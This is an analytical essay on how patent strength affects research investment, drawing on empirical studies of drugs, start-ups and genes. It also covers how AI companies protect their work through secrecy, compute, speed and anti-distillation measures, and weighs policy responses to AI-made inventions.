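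Gaessler and Wagner used chance variation in staffing to help isolate the effect of losing a patent. The examiner who granted a patent sometimes sits on the panel that hears a challenge to it, and those panels revoke fewer patents. The examiner's presence shouldn't depend on how promising the drug is. Simply comparing drugs that kept their patents with drugs that lost them would be misleading, because companies fight harder for the drugs they believe in.

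They found that a drug's chance of approval fell by about 3.5% for each year of exclusivity it lost, and they compare this with an overall approval rate of 30.5%. The 3.5% could be a proportional change, which would lower the approval rate to about 29.4%, or a change in percentage points, which would lower it to 27%. If each year matters equally, losing five years would lower the rate to about 25% on the first reading and 13% on the second, so anyone using the estimate needs to know which is meant.

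Companies mostly dropped a drug straight after losing its patent, without starting the next phase of trials. The effect was clearer early in development, when most of the money had yet to be spent. Large companies with many other drugs in development responded more strongly than small ones. They could move the money and trial staff to another drug, whereas a small company may have had nothing else to develop. Large companies may therefore have changed which drugs they worked on without spending less overall.

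The estimate probably understates how much companies care about exclusivity, because these patents were invalidated only in Europe, while the study counts approvals in the United States, Europe or Japan. Challengers also tend to pick valuable patents, and companies are reluctant to give up their best drugs. The study also can't include drugs that companies never began testing because the patents looked weak, which was Roin's main concern.

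Uncertainty about a patent may also delay research. Gaessler and Wagner cite a 2016 study by Wagner and Wakeman, which found that drugs were more likely to succeed, and reached the market faster, once the patent office had settled whether they were patentable. Uncertainty about how courts will treat AI could therefore slow some projects even if the courts eventually uphold their patents.

Because a patent's term runs during the trials, drugs that need long trials get less protection. Ignoring extensions, a drug that takes five years to develop gets 15 years of protected sales and one that takes 15 years gets five. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams studied cancer, where trials are shorter for late-stage treatments than for early-stage treatments or prevention. They found that private research is skewed away from the longer projects, and that many years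 of life are apparently lost as a result.

The skew toward short trials could reflect impatient managers and investors as well as short protection. An impatient company would avoid a 15-year project even if its patent started on the day of approval. The skew alone therefore doesn't show how many more long trials companies would run if patents lasted longer. Refusing a patent for obviousness would affect drugs that need long trials the least, since in Europe regulatory exclusivity may outlast their patents anyway.

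More patent protection doesn't always lead to many more new drugs. Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, found that when companies held several patents on the same drug, the additional patents substantially delayed generic competition but only minimally increased new drug development.

This may not conflict with Gaessler and Wagner's result. A company that loses a patent during trials can still stop the trials and save most of the cost. Additional patents on a drug often come later, and the sales they add are far in the future. At a 10% discount rate, $1 million of profit in 20 years is worth about $150,000 today. If courts refused more of these later patents as obvious but upheld the patent on the molecule, companies might do almost as much research as before.

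### Start-ups and small firms with one patent at stake

Some patent examiners grant far more applications than others, and which examiner a start-up gets is largely luck. A start-up's chance of getting a patent therefore varies in ways that are arguably unrelated to its quality, as NBER's *Patent Awards Stoke Startup Growth* explains. Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist used this variation in *What is a Patent Worth?* to compare start-ups that had filed their first US application since 2001.

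Start-ups that won a patent by drawing a lenient examiner had 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. The percentages compare growth rather than size, so if an unlucky start-up went from 10 employees to 20, a similar lucky one would have about 25. The lucky start-ups also produced more and better follow-on inventions.

A first patent seems to help a start-up mainly by attracting money from venture capitalists, banks and public investors. In a later summary, Farre-Mensa and colleagues report that a second patent had no statistically significant effect on a start-up's ability to raise venture capital, possibly because investors learn most of what they need from the first.

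This experiment resembles a higher bar in that the applications whose outcome depends on the examiner are borderline, and a stricter standard would refuse many of them. But the start-ups that were refused patents were competing for money with others that had them. If neither of two start-ups could get a patent, an investor might judge them on their products and fund the better one. The 55% and 80% figures therefore shouldn't be used to predict how much start-ups as a group would shrink.

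*Patent rights, innovation, and firm exit* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2018) studied firms that lost a patent in court. The Federal Circuit assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so the study could use these differences to estimate the effect of losing a patent. On average, the loss led the owner to obtain 50% fewer patents over the next five years. The effect was large for small and medium-sized firms, especially if they faced many large competitors, and for patents at the centre of a firm's research. The study found no significant effect on large firms.

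The *Alice* results show that fewer patents don't necessarily mean less research. But the law hadn't changed for the firms in Galasso and Schankerman's study, and they could protect their next invention as easily as before. They had less reason to stop patenting, so a drop in their patenting is more likely to reflect a drop in invention. The bigger doubt is how typical these firms are, since few patents are valuable enough to fight over in an appeals court.

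### Research by other firms

An earlier paper, *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015), used the same random assignment of judges to study how inventors other than the patent's owner responded. After the court struck down a patent, later patents cited it 50% more often on average. The increase occurred in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from small firms building on patents that large firms had owned.

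This fits Bessen and Maskin's argument that patents can block later research when licensing fails. However, citations measure research imperfectly, because a court case may draw attention to a patent, and an inventor may be more willing to cite it once its owner can no longer sue.

The two papers suggest that striking down a patent can reduce or increase research, depending on who owns it. A small owner may do less research, while a large owner does about as much as before and its small rivals do more. An official estimating the effect of a higher bar would want to know which firms own the patents that would fail.

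Genes allow a more direct test because researchers can count the scientific studies and commercial projects that involve a particular gene. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have made patents look better for follow-on innovation than they were. After accounting for this in two ways, Sampat and Williams found that, on average, gene patents had no sizable effect on follow-on innovation.

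A different kind of protection did hold back later work. The private company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, and restricted who could use its data by contract. Its control over a gene lasted at most two years and ended when the public project sequenced the same gene. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

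Two years of Celera's contracts did more harm to follow-on research than a 20-year patent. The most likely explanation is that a patent publishes the gene's sequence, so other scientists can study it before deciding whether to buy a licence, while Celera's users had to accept its terms before they could work with the data. If that's right, a higher bar for patents could reduce follow-on research by pushing firms towards contracts and secrecy.

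The main doubt about the Celera study is whether Celera's genes were comparable to the others, since the public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first. However, Williams got similar results with several methods. Neither gene study shows whether companies would have found the genes without the prospect of protection.

### Countries that strengthened their patents

All of this evidence is about particular fields, firms or patents. Josh Lerner's *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (2002) covers 177 changes in patent policy across 60 countries. When a country strengthened patent protection, its own inventors filed few additional applications.

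Lerner also counted their applications in Great Britain, where the change didn't apply, because these were a better guide to how much they were inventing. He found little increase there either. The remaining difficulty is that governments don't change patent law at random. Acikalin and colleagues note that many relaxed trade restrictions at the same time.

Stronger patents increased research more in richer countries and in those that had started with weak protection. If this also works in reverse, a country with strong patents could make them slightly harder to get without losing much research, but each further tightening would reduce research by more than the last. That would be another reason for courts to tighten the standard slowly.

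### Effects by field and firm size

The table brings these results together. "No estimate" means that the study didn't separate that group or measure that effect.

| Field | Smaller firms' own research | Larger firms' own research | Research by others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and business methods | R&D rises, but profits and valuations fall | No clear change in R&D | More venture-backed competitors | Acikalin and colleagues |
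| Computers, electronics and medical instruments | No estimate | No estimate | More follow-on patents | Galasso and Schankerman |
| Medicines | Drop some drugs | Drop more drugs | No clear effect | Gaessler and Wagner; Galasso and Schankerman |
| Genes, with patents | No estimate | No estimate | Little effect | Sampat and Williams |
| Genes, with Celera's contracts | No estimate | No estimate | 20–30% less while the contracts apply | Williams |
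| Chemicals and mechanical technologies | No estimate | No estimate | No clear effect | Galasso and Schankerman |
| All fields, one patent lost in court | Far fewer new patents | No clear change | Rises if the owner was large | Galasso and Schankerman |
| All fields, start-up's first application refused | Slower growth and fewer follow-on inventions | Not applicable | No estimate | Farre-Mensa and colleagues |

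The effect of weaker patents on medical devices is especially hard to predict. More than four in five investors in Taylor's survey said they would invest less in devices if patents were harder to get, but striking down patents on medical instruments led other firms to do more follow-on research. The effect may depend on whether a device needs expensive trials.

The evidence of harm is clearer for medicines. Companies drop drugs when they lose protection, and other firms don't seem to make up for it by building on the freed inventions.

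### What is different about AI

In most of these cases, firms lost protection while invention cost about as much as before. AI could weaken patents and make inventing cheaper at the same time. Some software projects that firms would have dropped after a ruling like *Alice* could then go ahead without a patent, so weaker patents may do less damage than they did in these cases.

But AI may also make copying faster. After *Alice*, a rival still had to pay programmers to write its own version of a program. If an AI system can now write most of that program in a few days, losing a patent could hurt a firm more than it did then.

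Estimates for medicines should carry over better, because AI has much less effect on the main costs of developing them. Gaessler and Wagner cite a European Commission finding that drug companies spent 1.5% of their revenue on basic research, including the discovery of new compounds, and 15.5% on trials, tests and approval. Even if AI made the basic research free, it would save only about 9% of the combined cost.

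Diagnostics may be the best parallel to AI, since sequencing became cheaper while *Mayo* and *Myriad* weakened patents. If Sarnoff is right that investment held up, cheaper research may have compensated for the lost protection. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects, and a study that did would be very useful for predicting how AI will affect investment in research.

Another difference is that *Alice* weakened patents firms already owned, while a new AI tool can make only later filings obvious. Existing products would keep their protection, so profits and share prices should fall less at first than they did for small firms after *Alice*. But that wouldn't help a firm deciding whether to start a new project, because its new patent applications would have to clear the higher bar.

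Firms and investors could also respond to past rulings by moving to fields where patents were still strong. In Taylor's survey, a third of the investors who had acted on the rulings did this, and large drug companies could switch to other drug candidates. If AI makes inventions obvious in many fields at once, firms will have less reason to switch, but a firm that gives up a project may have no better-protected one to fund instead. More of the money taken out of abandoned projects could then leave research altogether.

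The most direct evidence on AI so far is about how firms protect their inventions. In a 2026 working paper that also appears in the Charles River Associates newsletter, Terrence Tianshuo Shi and three co-authors studied US patenting after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Firms that had relied on trade secrets moved towards patents, particularly where leaks or reverse engineering were a bigger threat. AI also made patent applications cheaper to write, but that alone wouldn't explain why the shift was larger where secrets were at greater risk.

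The study doesn't show whether these firms did more or less research. It also covers a period when the patent office hadn't made the obviousness test stricter because of AI, so patents were still a good alternative to secrecy. If courts make the test stricter later, the firms that have just made this switch could be among the most exposed.

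## How frontier AI companies protect their research

OpenAI makes little use of patents, and Anthropic makes even less. Both spend heavily on private frontier research, so they are a good test of how well other kinds of protection can work for a firm.

By late November 2026, Anthropic had committed to buy $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI $750 billion (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Not all of this is research spending, because the same computers also answer customers' requests. The money investors have already provided is a more cautious measure. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public (*Form S-1*, 2026) on 26 October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

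### Who holds the AI patents

*Inventing AI* (2026), from the patent-data company IFI Claims, counts AI patent applications for 2025. The table compares two large electronics and software companies with four newer AI developers. The zeros in it come from Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), which reported on the same data.

| Company | Applications worldwide | US applications |
|---|---|---|
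| Samsung | 2,162 | 682 |
| Google | 1,672 | 671 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

Generative AI patenting is growing quickly outside the frontier companies. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, counts patent families, which group all filings for the same invention across countries. The number published rose from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. The largest owner is the Japanese investment company SoftBank with 2,985, nearly all of them filed in 2023. The Chinese insurer Ping An and China's state electricity company also rank highly. The number of patents a company owns is therefore a poor guide to whether it builds the best models. Only about 9% of the 2025 families included filings in more than one jurisdiction, partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home.

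Google is the exception among the leading developers. Its parent, Alphabet, owns 1,083 generative AI patent families, the most of any US company. That figure doesn't separate out Google DeepMind, the group's main AI laboratory. Google also patents inventions from its many other businesses, so its portfolio doesn't show that building a frontier model requires patents. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and Google later obtained a US patent on a version of it. That patent hasn't kept OpenAI or Anthropic out of the market.

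Counts of OpenAI's patents differ, but all are small compared with IBM's 9,000 active AI patent families. IFI Claims lists 35 applications for 2025 alone, while WIPO lists 35 filings in total by late 2025. Rapacke Law Group's *What Founders Must Know Before the Most Valuable AI Patents Lock Them* cites one count of 69 families covering about 35 inventions and another of about 140 patents in 75 families. None of these counts includes recent applications that are still confidential.

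OpenAI's patent portfolio is growing, though. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) called the company's reputation for avoiding patents years out of date, since eleven of its patents and applications had appeared that year and it was seeking unusually fast grants. WIPO finds that OpenAI mostly patents product features, such as tools for editing text or generating code, and not the basic design of its models. This makes sense because anyone can see when a rival copies a feature, while a rival's training methods are hidden. PatentVest adds that OpenAI published some of its science years ago and can no longer patent it.

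### Patents as a defence

In October 2024, OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. A lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) described the pledge as partly a public relations move. A company that owns patents can threaten to countersue a competitor that sues it first. Anthropic seems to have bought patents for a similar purpose. PatentVest finds that it owns about 17 patent families but originally filed only about one of them. IFI Claims' figure of eight applications in one year is hard to reconcile with this, unless some of them cover the same invention or came from an earlier owner.

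Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents (Quinn 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). A Texas company later sued Anthropic over patents on attention, a technique that language models use to relate words to one another (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). Threatening to countersue doesn't work against a plaintiff whose whole business is owning patents, because it has no products that could infringe OpenAI's or Anthropic's patents.

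### Keeping weights and methods secret

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals the file and has enough computers can run the model without paying for the research. The training methods are valuable too, but they are spread across many documents and people.

Protecting the weights can slow research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model while it strengthened its defences against theft.

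Suppose a new model would earn an extra $1 billion a month until rivals catch up, six months after its planned launch. If the company delays the launch by a month to strengthen its defences against theft, and its rivals keep to their schedule, it earns $5 billion instead of $6 billion. If theft would wipe out the whole $6 billion and the defences would prevent it, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of theft would otherwise be more than one in six. The real threshold is probably lower, since the same defences also protect later models.

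Companies find it harder to protect their research from departing employees than from thieves, because employees can legally take their general skills to a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a rival. Its courts have also rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, so a company usually can't block a move just because the employee knows its secrets.

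In the best-known lawsuit over this, xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its employees to get its trade secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what departing employees had done without showing that OpenAI itself had taken or used the secrets, but let xAI revise it. A patent owner, by contrast, has to prove that a rival uses the invention, but not how the rival learned about it.

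Trade secret cases are easier to prove when someone copies files. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. But a researcher may leave no evidence if she remembers that a training method failed and tells her new employer, saving it three months.

A company also has to tell the court exactly what its secret is. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* describes *Applied Predictive Technologies v. MarketDial*, in which the plaintiff lost because it hadn't identified its alleged secrets clearly enough. Identifying secrets is difficult for an AI company that changes its training methods every few weeks, and training data raises similar problems. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) recommends identifying the secrets well before anyone takes them, and combining trade-secret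 protection with contracts and limits on access.

Secrecy can also hinder outside scrutiny. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* points out that regulators can't easily audit a model's training data, because the data is hard to trace once training has turned it into weights. The law firm warns developers not to rely on trade secrets alone, because the European Union may require them to disclose more. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, people who suspect that an algorithm discriminated against them often can't examine it because it is proprietary. The article proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers as one remedy.

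### Computing power

A rival that learns how to train a frontier model still needs hardware to do it, and most companies can't afford the hardware. The cost of computing power therefore protects the leading developers against small imitators even when their secrets leak.

Computing power doesn't protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from each other, because all three can buy computers on a huge scale. Parekh's comparison gives the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same score, 174, on a combined index of AI benchmarks. If hardware or secrets gave either company a large lead over the other, that lead should have shown up in the scores.

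Cheaper methods can also shrink the advantage. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that, according to IFI Claims, performed as well as ChatGPT for a fraction of the investment. Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use, lost about $600 billion of market value in one day. Its share price has since recovered and companies have kept ordering hardware, so investors evidently still expect scale to matter.

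### Releasing the next model first

WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, and uses patents as a supplement. A head start over competitors protects AI companies unusually well because they can sell access to a new model worldwide on the day it is ready. A company might replace that model more than once before a patent application filed the same day became public.

The disadvantage is that the company can never stop. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own research, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thinks its models fell behind in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That growth disappointed him, though it would be high in most other industries. In a market growing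 this fast, a company in second place can still pay for a lot of research. It might not be able to if the market stopped growing, because customers can usually switch easily to a better model.

### Terms of use and distillation

Selling access to a model keeps its weights private but reveals its answers. Competitors can collect those answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of use generally forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing model.

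Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation, involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer, so a simple per-account limit wouldn't have stopped it.

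The terms of use are a weak legal defence. They are a contract, so they bind only the people who accept them, not a third party that later downloads the distilled model. Suing a foreign company for breaking them is also slow, and a court in its country may not enforce an American judgment.

Trade-secret law might reach further. Buying a product and studying it is normally legal, and a company that sells answers to the public can't easily claim that each answer is a secret. But the law forbids obtaining a secret by deception, and using fake accounts looks like deception. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer could argue that its model is like the database, but the quotes were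 pieces of the database itself, whereas a distilled model only imitates the original's behaviour.

Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes how US companies have mostly treated distillation as a problem with China. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers automatically. By April, the White House science office was treating distillation as a national security issue. But domestic competitors could use the same technique, and national security measures aimed at China wouldn't stop them.

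More patents probably wouldn't have helped much either. A patent on Anthropic's training method wouldn't cover a rival that used distillation, which is a different method. A US patent also doesn't normally cover work done in China. The law makes an exception for importing goods made abroad by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit decided in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this applies to physical goods and not to information, which a model's weights resemble much more closely.

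Technical defences seem to have worked better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That range matters because a campaign that would have collected 16 million exchanges would still collect 1.6 million after a 90% cut, but only 160,000 after a 99% cut. Anthropic also can't count harvesting it fails to detect, and a distiller may need less data if it picks its questions well. According to the same post, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, targeted the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models.

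Nineteenth-century chemical firms patented more in response to better chemical analysis, but AI companies are responding to distillation with stronger security, partly because patents would be so poorly suited to the problem.

### Giving mathematics away

These companies also publish results that cost them money to produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

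That month OpenAI also published a faster method for multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). The best known method had needed about *n*^2.37 operations to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and the new one needs about *n*^2.25. In November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

OpenAI gave up little patent protection by publishing, because nobody can patent a theorem and *Alice* makes it hard to patent a general method of calculation. OpenAI might have sought a patent on a particular use, such as a chip designed around the new method. In the United States an inventor can still apply within a year of publishing, but in Europe publication usually rules out a patent immediately.

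The release matters more for other people's patents. A chip designer who files after October 2026 has to show that the design wouldn't have been obvious to an engineer who had read OpenAI's paper. These manuscripts should be stronger prior art than millions of unread machine-written pages, because mathematicians can find them and many can be checked by computer. About 45% come with proof code for this, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But a correct proof doesn't show an engineer how to build anything, and many of the 372 problems are far from any industrial use, so the effect on patents will probably be small outside computing.

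The commercial value of what OpenAI gave away is less clear. Most of the work in running an AI model is matrix multiplication, so a better method could be valuable. For matrices with 10,000 rows, reducing the exponent by 0.12 would make the calculation about three times faster if nothing else changed (10,000^0.12 ≈ 3). But earlier record-breaking methods involved so much extra work that they were useless for matrices of any realistic size, and the new one may have the same problem. If it could save even 1% of OpenAI's $750 billion in computing commitments, keeping it secret would have been worth $7.5 billion, though OpenAI probably doesn't expect savings like that soon.

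OpenAI does gain a public demonstration of a model that nobody outside the company can use. Customers and investors can see what the model achieved, and researchers may want to work with it. A competitor can read all 722 manuscripts without learning how OpenAI trained the model, and they contain far too little text to distill the model from. A drug company would be doing something similar if it published a few hundred molecules it had no plans to sell and kept its screening model private.

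### Why this wouldn't work for a drug

OpenAI and Anthropic show that firms can raise and commit enormous sums for research with very few patents. They could do this even if they kept only a small share of the value of what they invent. If AI models are worth $2 trillion to their users and a developer keeps 5%, it earns $100 billion. A firm that invents a better pump seal can't fund its research with 5% of the seal's value. AI companies might also spend even more if they had better protection.

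The biggest difference from drug research is that an AI company can sell billions of answers without handing over the model's weights, while a drug company puts its molecule in every pill. Generic manufacturers can also rely on the original trials, but a developer that copies Claude, Anthropic's model, still has to persuade customers that the copy works. AI companies also start earning soon after they finish training a model. A drug company may wait a decade, during which being first brings in no money.

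A materials company is again in between. It might stay ahead by steadily improving a secret manufacturing process, but an aircraft manufacturer won't switch to a new alloy every few months.

Only 766 of the 37,808 generative AI patent families that WIPO counted for 2025 involved molecules, genes or proteins, a small share that Foley & Lardner remarks on. These are patents on generative AI itself, not on the drugs that companies find with it, so the low number doesn't show that medicine is moving away from patents too. If Anthropic or OpenAI took a drug through clinical trials, it would need a patent on the molecule as much as any other drug company.

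## Choosing a policy response

AI could lead to two opposite mistakes in patent policy. Firms may stop developing useful products because they can't patent them, or they may get patents on products the public would have had anyway. Most possible responses reduce one risk but increase the other.

| Response | Problem it addresses | Whom it pays | Cost to the public | How firms could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
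| Let the bar rise with AI | Patents on inventions that would have appeared anyway | Nobody directly, but customers and imitators gain | Firms drop some products that are expensive to develop | Publish masses of machine-written text to block rivals' patents |
| Keep a skilled person without AI | Loss of patents that pay for development | Whoever files first | High prices for products that needed no patent | Patent AI suggestions in bulk |
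| Ask whether the patent was needed | Unnecessary patents, without penalising expensive development | Firms whose product nobody else would have developed | Uncertainty and longer court cases | Write internal documents for a future judge |
| Shorter or narrower rights for AI-made inventions | Rewards far larger than the cost of inventing | Owners of AI systems, but less than now | Less money to develop what AI finds | Hide the AI |
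| Longer regulatory exclusivity | Copiers who avoid paying for trials | Firms that complete the trials | More years of high prices | Run new trials of trivial changes |
| Prizes, grants and tax credits | Research that sales can't pay for | Winners, chosen applicants or anyone who spends | Taxes | Exaggerate results or relabel ordinary spending as research |
| Rules that encourage disclosure | Secrecy and repeated failures | Firms that share results | Fees, and less research if sharing is compulsory | Sell fake or useless results |

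### Moving the bar for everyone

Courts can let the bar for non-obviousness rise without a new law. But the same test applies to all inventions, so reasoning that removes an unnecessary patent on a scheduling program could also remove one needed to fund a drug. Judging obviousness by what a skilled person could do without AI would protect the drug patent, but it would also let firms patent thousands of routine AI suggestions. In one model that de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite, a firm has less incentive to develop a new product when its rival's patent portfolio grows.

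The US patent office has faced a flood of easily made inventions before. In the 1990s, better gene sequencing led to a surge of patent applications for small fragments of DNA, and the office estimated that one examiner would need more than 90 years to get through them. The office successfully pressed for a stricter usefulness test, which required applicants to explain what the gene did.

A similar rule could require applicants with long lists of AI suggestions to show how each one is useful. Firms would find this harder to evade than a rule about AI, because they would have to supply test results. But drug companies apply for patents years before they know whether a molecule helps patients, so the rule would have to accept laboratory evidence.

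Abramowicz and Duffy's inducement standard could in principle keep the drug patent and refuse the software patent. But if judges relied on firms' budgets to apply it, any firm could, before each project, commission a memo concluding that it needed a patent to go ahead. Rivals' actions at the time are better evidence, but most firms keep their abandoned projects secret.

### Separate rights for AI-made inventions

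De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest thinking of an AI system and everything it invents as one "mega invention". A full patent on every output could overpay the owner, so AI-made inventions should in theory have their own rules, perhaps with shorter or narrower rights.

But they argue against a separate system. A firm choosing between hiring pharmacologists and buying an AI system should pick whichever finds the drug more efficiently, regardless of which kind of patent it will get. Other industries would also lobby for their own special rules. And the TRIPS agreement, the main international treaty on intellectual property, requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing, though a new right that isn't called a patent might avoid this requirement.

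Kappos (2026), a former director of the patent office, makes a broader objection in *America's Technology-Neutral Patent System Is a Competitive Advantage*. He opposes bills that would make patent rights depend on the type of technology.

The practical objection is that firms would hide their use of AI. Suppose an ordinary patent is worth $50 million and the special AI right $30 million. If a firm caught hiding its AI use loses all protection for the invention, hiding still pays unless the chance of being caught is above 40%. If the patent office only converts the patent into the AI right, hiding pays unless the firm is certain to be caught.

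Business-method patents provide a precedent. In 2000 the patent office began requiring a second examiner to review some business-method applications before allowing them. The law professor Meurer notes that the Federal Trade Commission praised this review and supported expanding it. But according to a 2006 study by Allison and Hunter, cited by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, applicants reworded their applications to avoid the extra review.

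IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) found that the share of applications allowed ranged from 4.3% to 43% across ten examining units that handled business methods. Some of this gap must reflect differences in the inventions, but applicants still had good reason to avoid the strictest unit.

The same thing happened after *Alice* weakened software patents. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) describes a strategy of emphasising technical features in the title, abstract and first claim to keep an application out of the business-method class. It also reports that the class was receiving substantially fewer applications, though firms may have been seeking fewer business-method patents. By 2020 patent lawyers could attend webinars on how the patent office assigns applications to examiners (IPWatchdog, *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair*,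 2020). Lim's *The Influence of Alice* (2021) discusses evidence that applicants in different fields used very different strategies, with varying success.

AI use would be even easier to hide. An application for a business method has to describe the method, so an examiner can at least recognize it however it is worded. An application for a molecule doesn't have to say how anyone found it. Proof would usually have to come from laboratory records in a lawsuit years later, and most patents never reach court. Officials would also have to define an AI-made invention. If a chemist picks one of 50 compounds that a model suggested and then alters it herself, it isn't clear whether the result counts as AI-made.

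A voluntary scheme would avoid some of these problems. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that a firm could ask the patent office to certify that its AI system reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then grant patents on the system's output without fully examining each invention. In return, the patents might expire sooner, or the firm might have to license them on reasonable terms. The firm could still send its best inventions through ordinary examination, so it would have no reason to hide the AI.

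Certification would have its own problems. Even if 95% of a certified system's output deserved patents, 10,000 applications would produce 500 undeserved patents. The system's output could also become obvious once competitors had equally good tools, so the patent office would have to compare certified systems with the rest of the field regularly. The scheme could also enlarge already large patent portfolios, and its shorter patent term might violate TRIPS.

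### Filing without naming an inventor

An invention that is not obvious can still be unpatentable if no human invented it. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) requires an inventor to have had "a specific, settled idea" of the solution, not just a general research plan. Examiners presume that applicants have named the right inventors, but they must reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor.

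Rich and Borella (2025) point out that this guidance rests on the same court decisions as the 2024 version it replaced. They see the change as one of emphasis, which encourages examiners to be more flexible and grant more patents. A firm is therefore more likely to have trouble over inventorship in court than at the patent office.

The law firm Sterne Kessler, summarising its 2026 law review article, gives the example of the antibiotic DN1. An AI system generated 30 million candidate compounds, which filtering and selection reduced to 22. Scientists made and tested these and found that DN1 worked well against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Courts have held that confirming the activity of a molecule someone else conceived doesn't make the tester an inventor. The scientists could argue that nobody had conceived DN1 before they identified it, but they might not win.

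A patent's owner may be able to add a human co-inventor who was left out, but can't add an AI system, so a court that decided the AI had done the inventing might have to strike down the patent. Sterne Kessler proposes letting any owner of an invention file for a patent without naming an inventor or providing an inventor's oath. It rejects the alternative of forgiving inventorship errors that involve AI, because this would encourage people to exaggerate their own contributions.

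The proposal would help firms that develop AI-found drugs, but it would also allow some patents on inventions that needed no reward. It would also remove one reason to hide AI use. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises firms to document the human contribution and avoid naming AI systems in application materials. The advice is sensible under current law, but it makes AI-assisted inventions harder for researchers to count.

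However, the proposal wouldn't make an obvious invention patentable. If any chemist with a public model would have found DN1, changing who may file the application wouldn't help. Firms might also keep hiding their AI use, because admitting that a common tool found the molecule in an afternoon would help a challenger show that it was obvious.

Inventorship is less of a problem under European law. Wang (2025), in *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity*, notes that the European Patent Convention and German law have no way to enforce the requirement to name the true inventor. A patent on an AI-found molecule might therefore survive in Germany but fail in the United States. Wang sees good arguments for and against patenting such inventions, and would judge patent law together with AI regulation, which can impose higher costs on European inventors.

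### Paying for the trials

Extending regulatory exclusivity from five years to seven would let the unpatentable drug recover its cost. The drug costs $64 million and earns $10 million for each year without copies, so it would earn $70 million over seven years, compared with $50 million over five.

The two extra years of exclusivity would cost the public less than they seem to, because exclusivity runs alongside any patent. Suppose that six out of ten new drugs have patents that outlast the exclusivity. The other four have no patent. Two of them would be abandoned without the extra years, and the last two would have been developed with only five years. If each extra year is worth $10 million to a drug's maker, the public pays $40 million more for the last two drugs, and in return gets two drugs it wouldn't have had. The public also has to pay for those additional drugs, and some patients will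 go without one or more of the four while prices are high.

In practice the cost would be somewhat higher, because exclusivity also protects drugs with weak patents that generic manufacturers would otherwise have overturned. A firm could try to extend its protection by testing a slow-release version of its drug shortly before exclusivity ends. Longer exclusivity should therefore depend on whether the new trials answered an important medical question.

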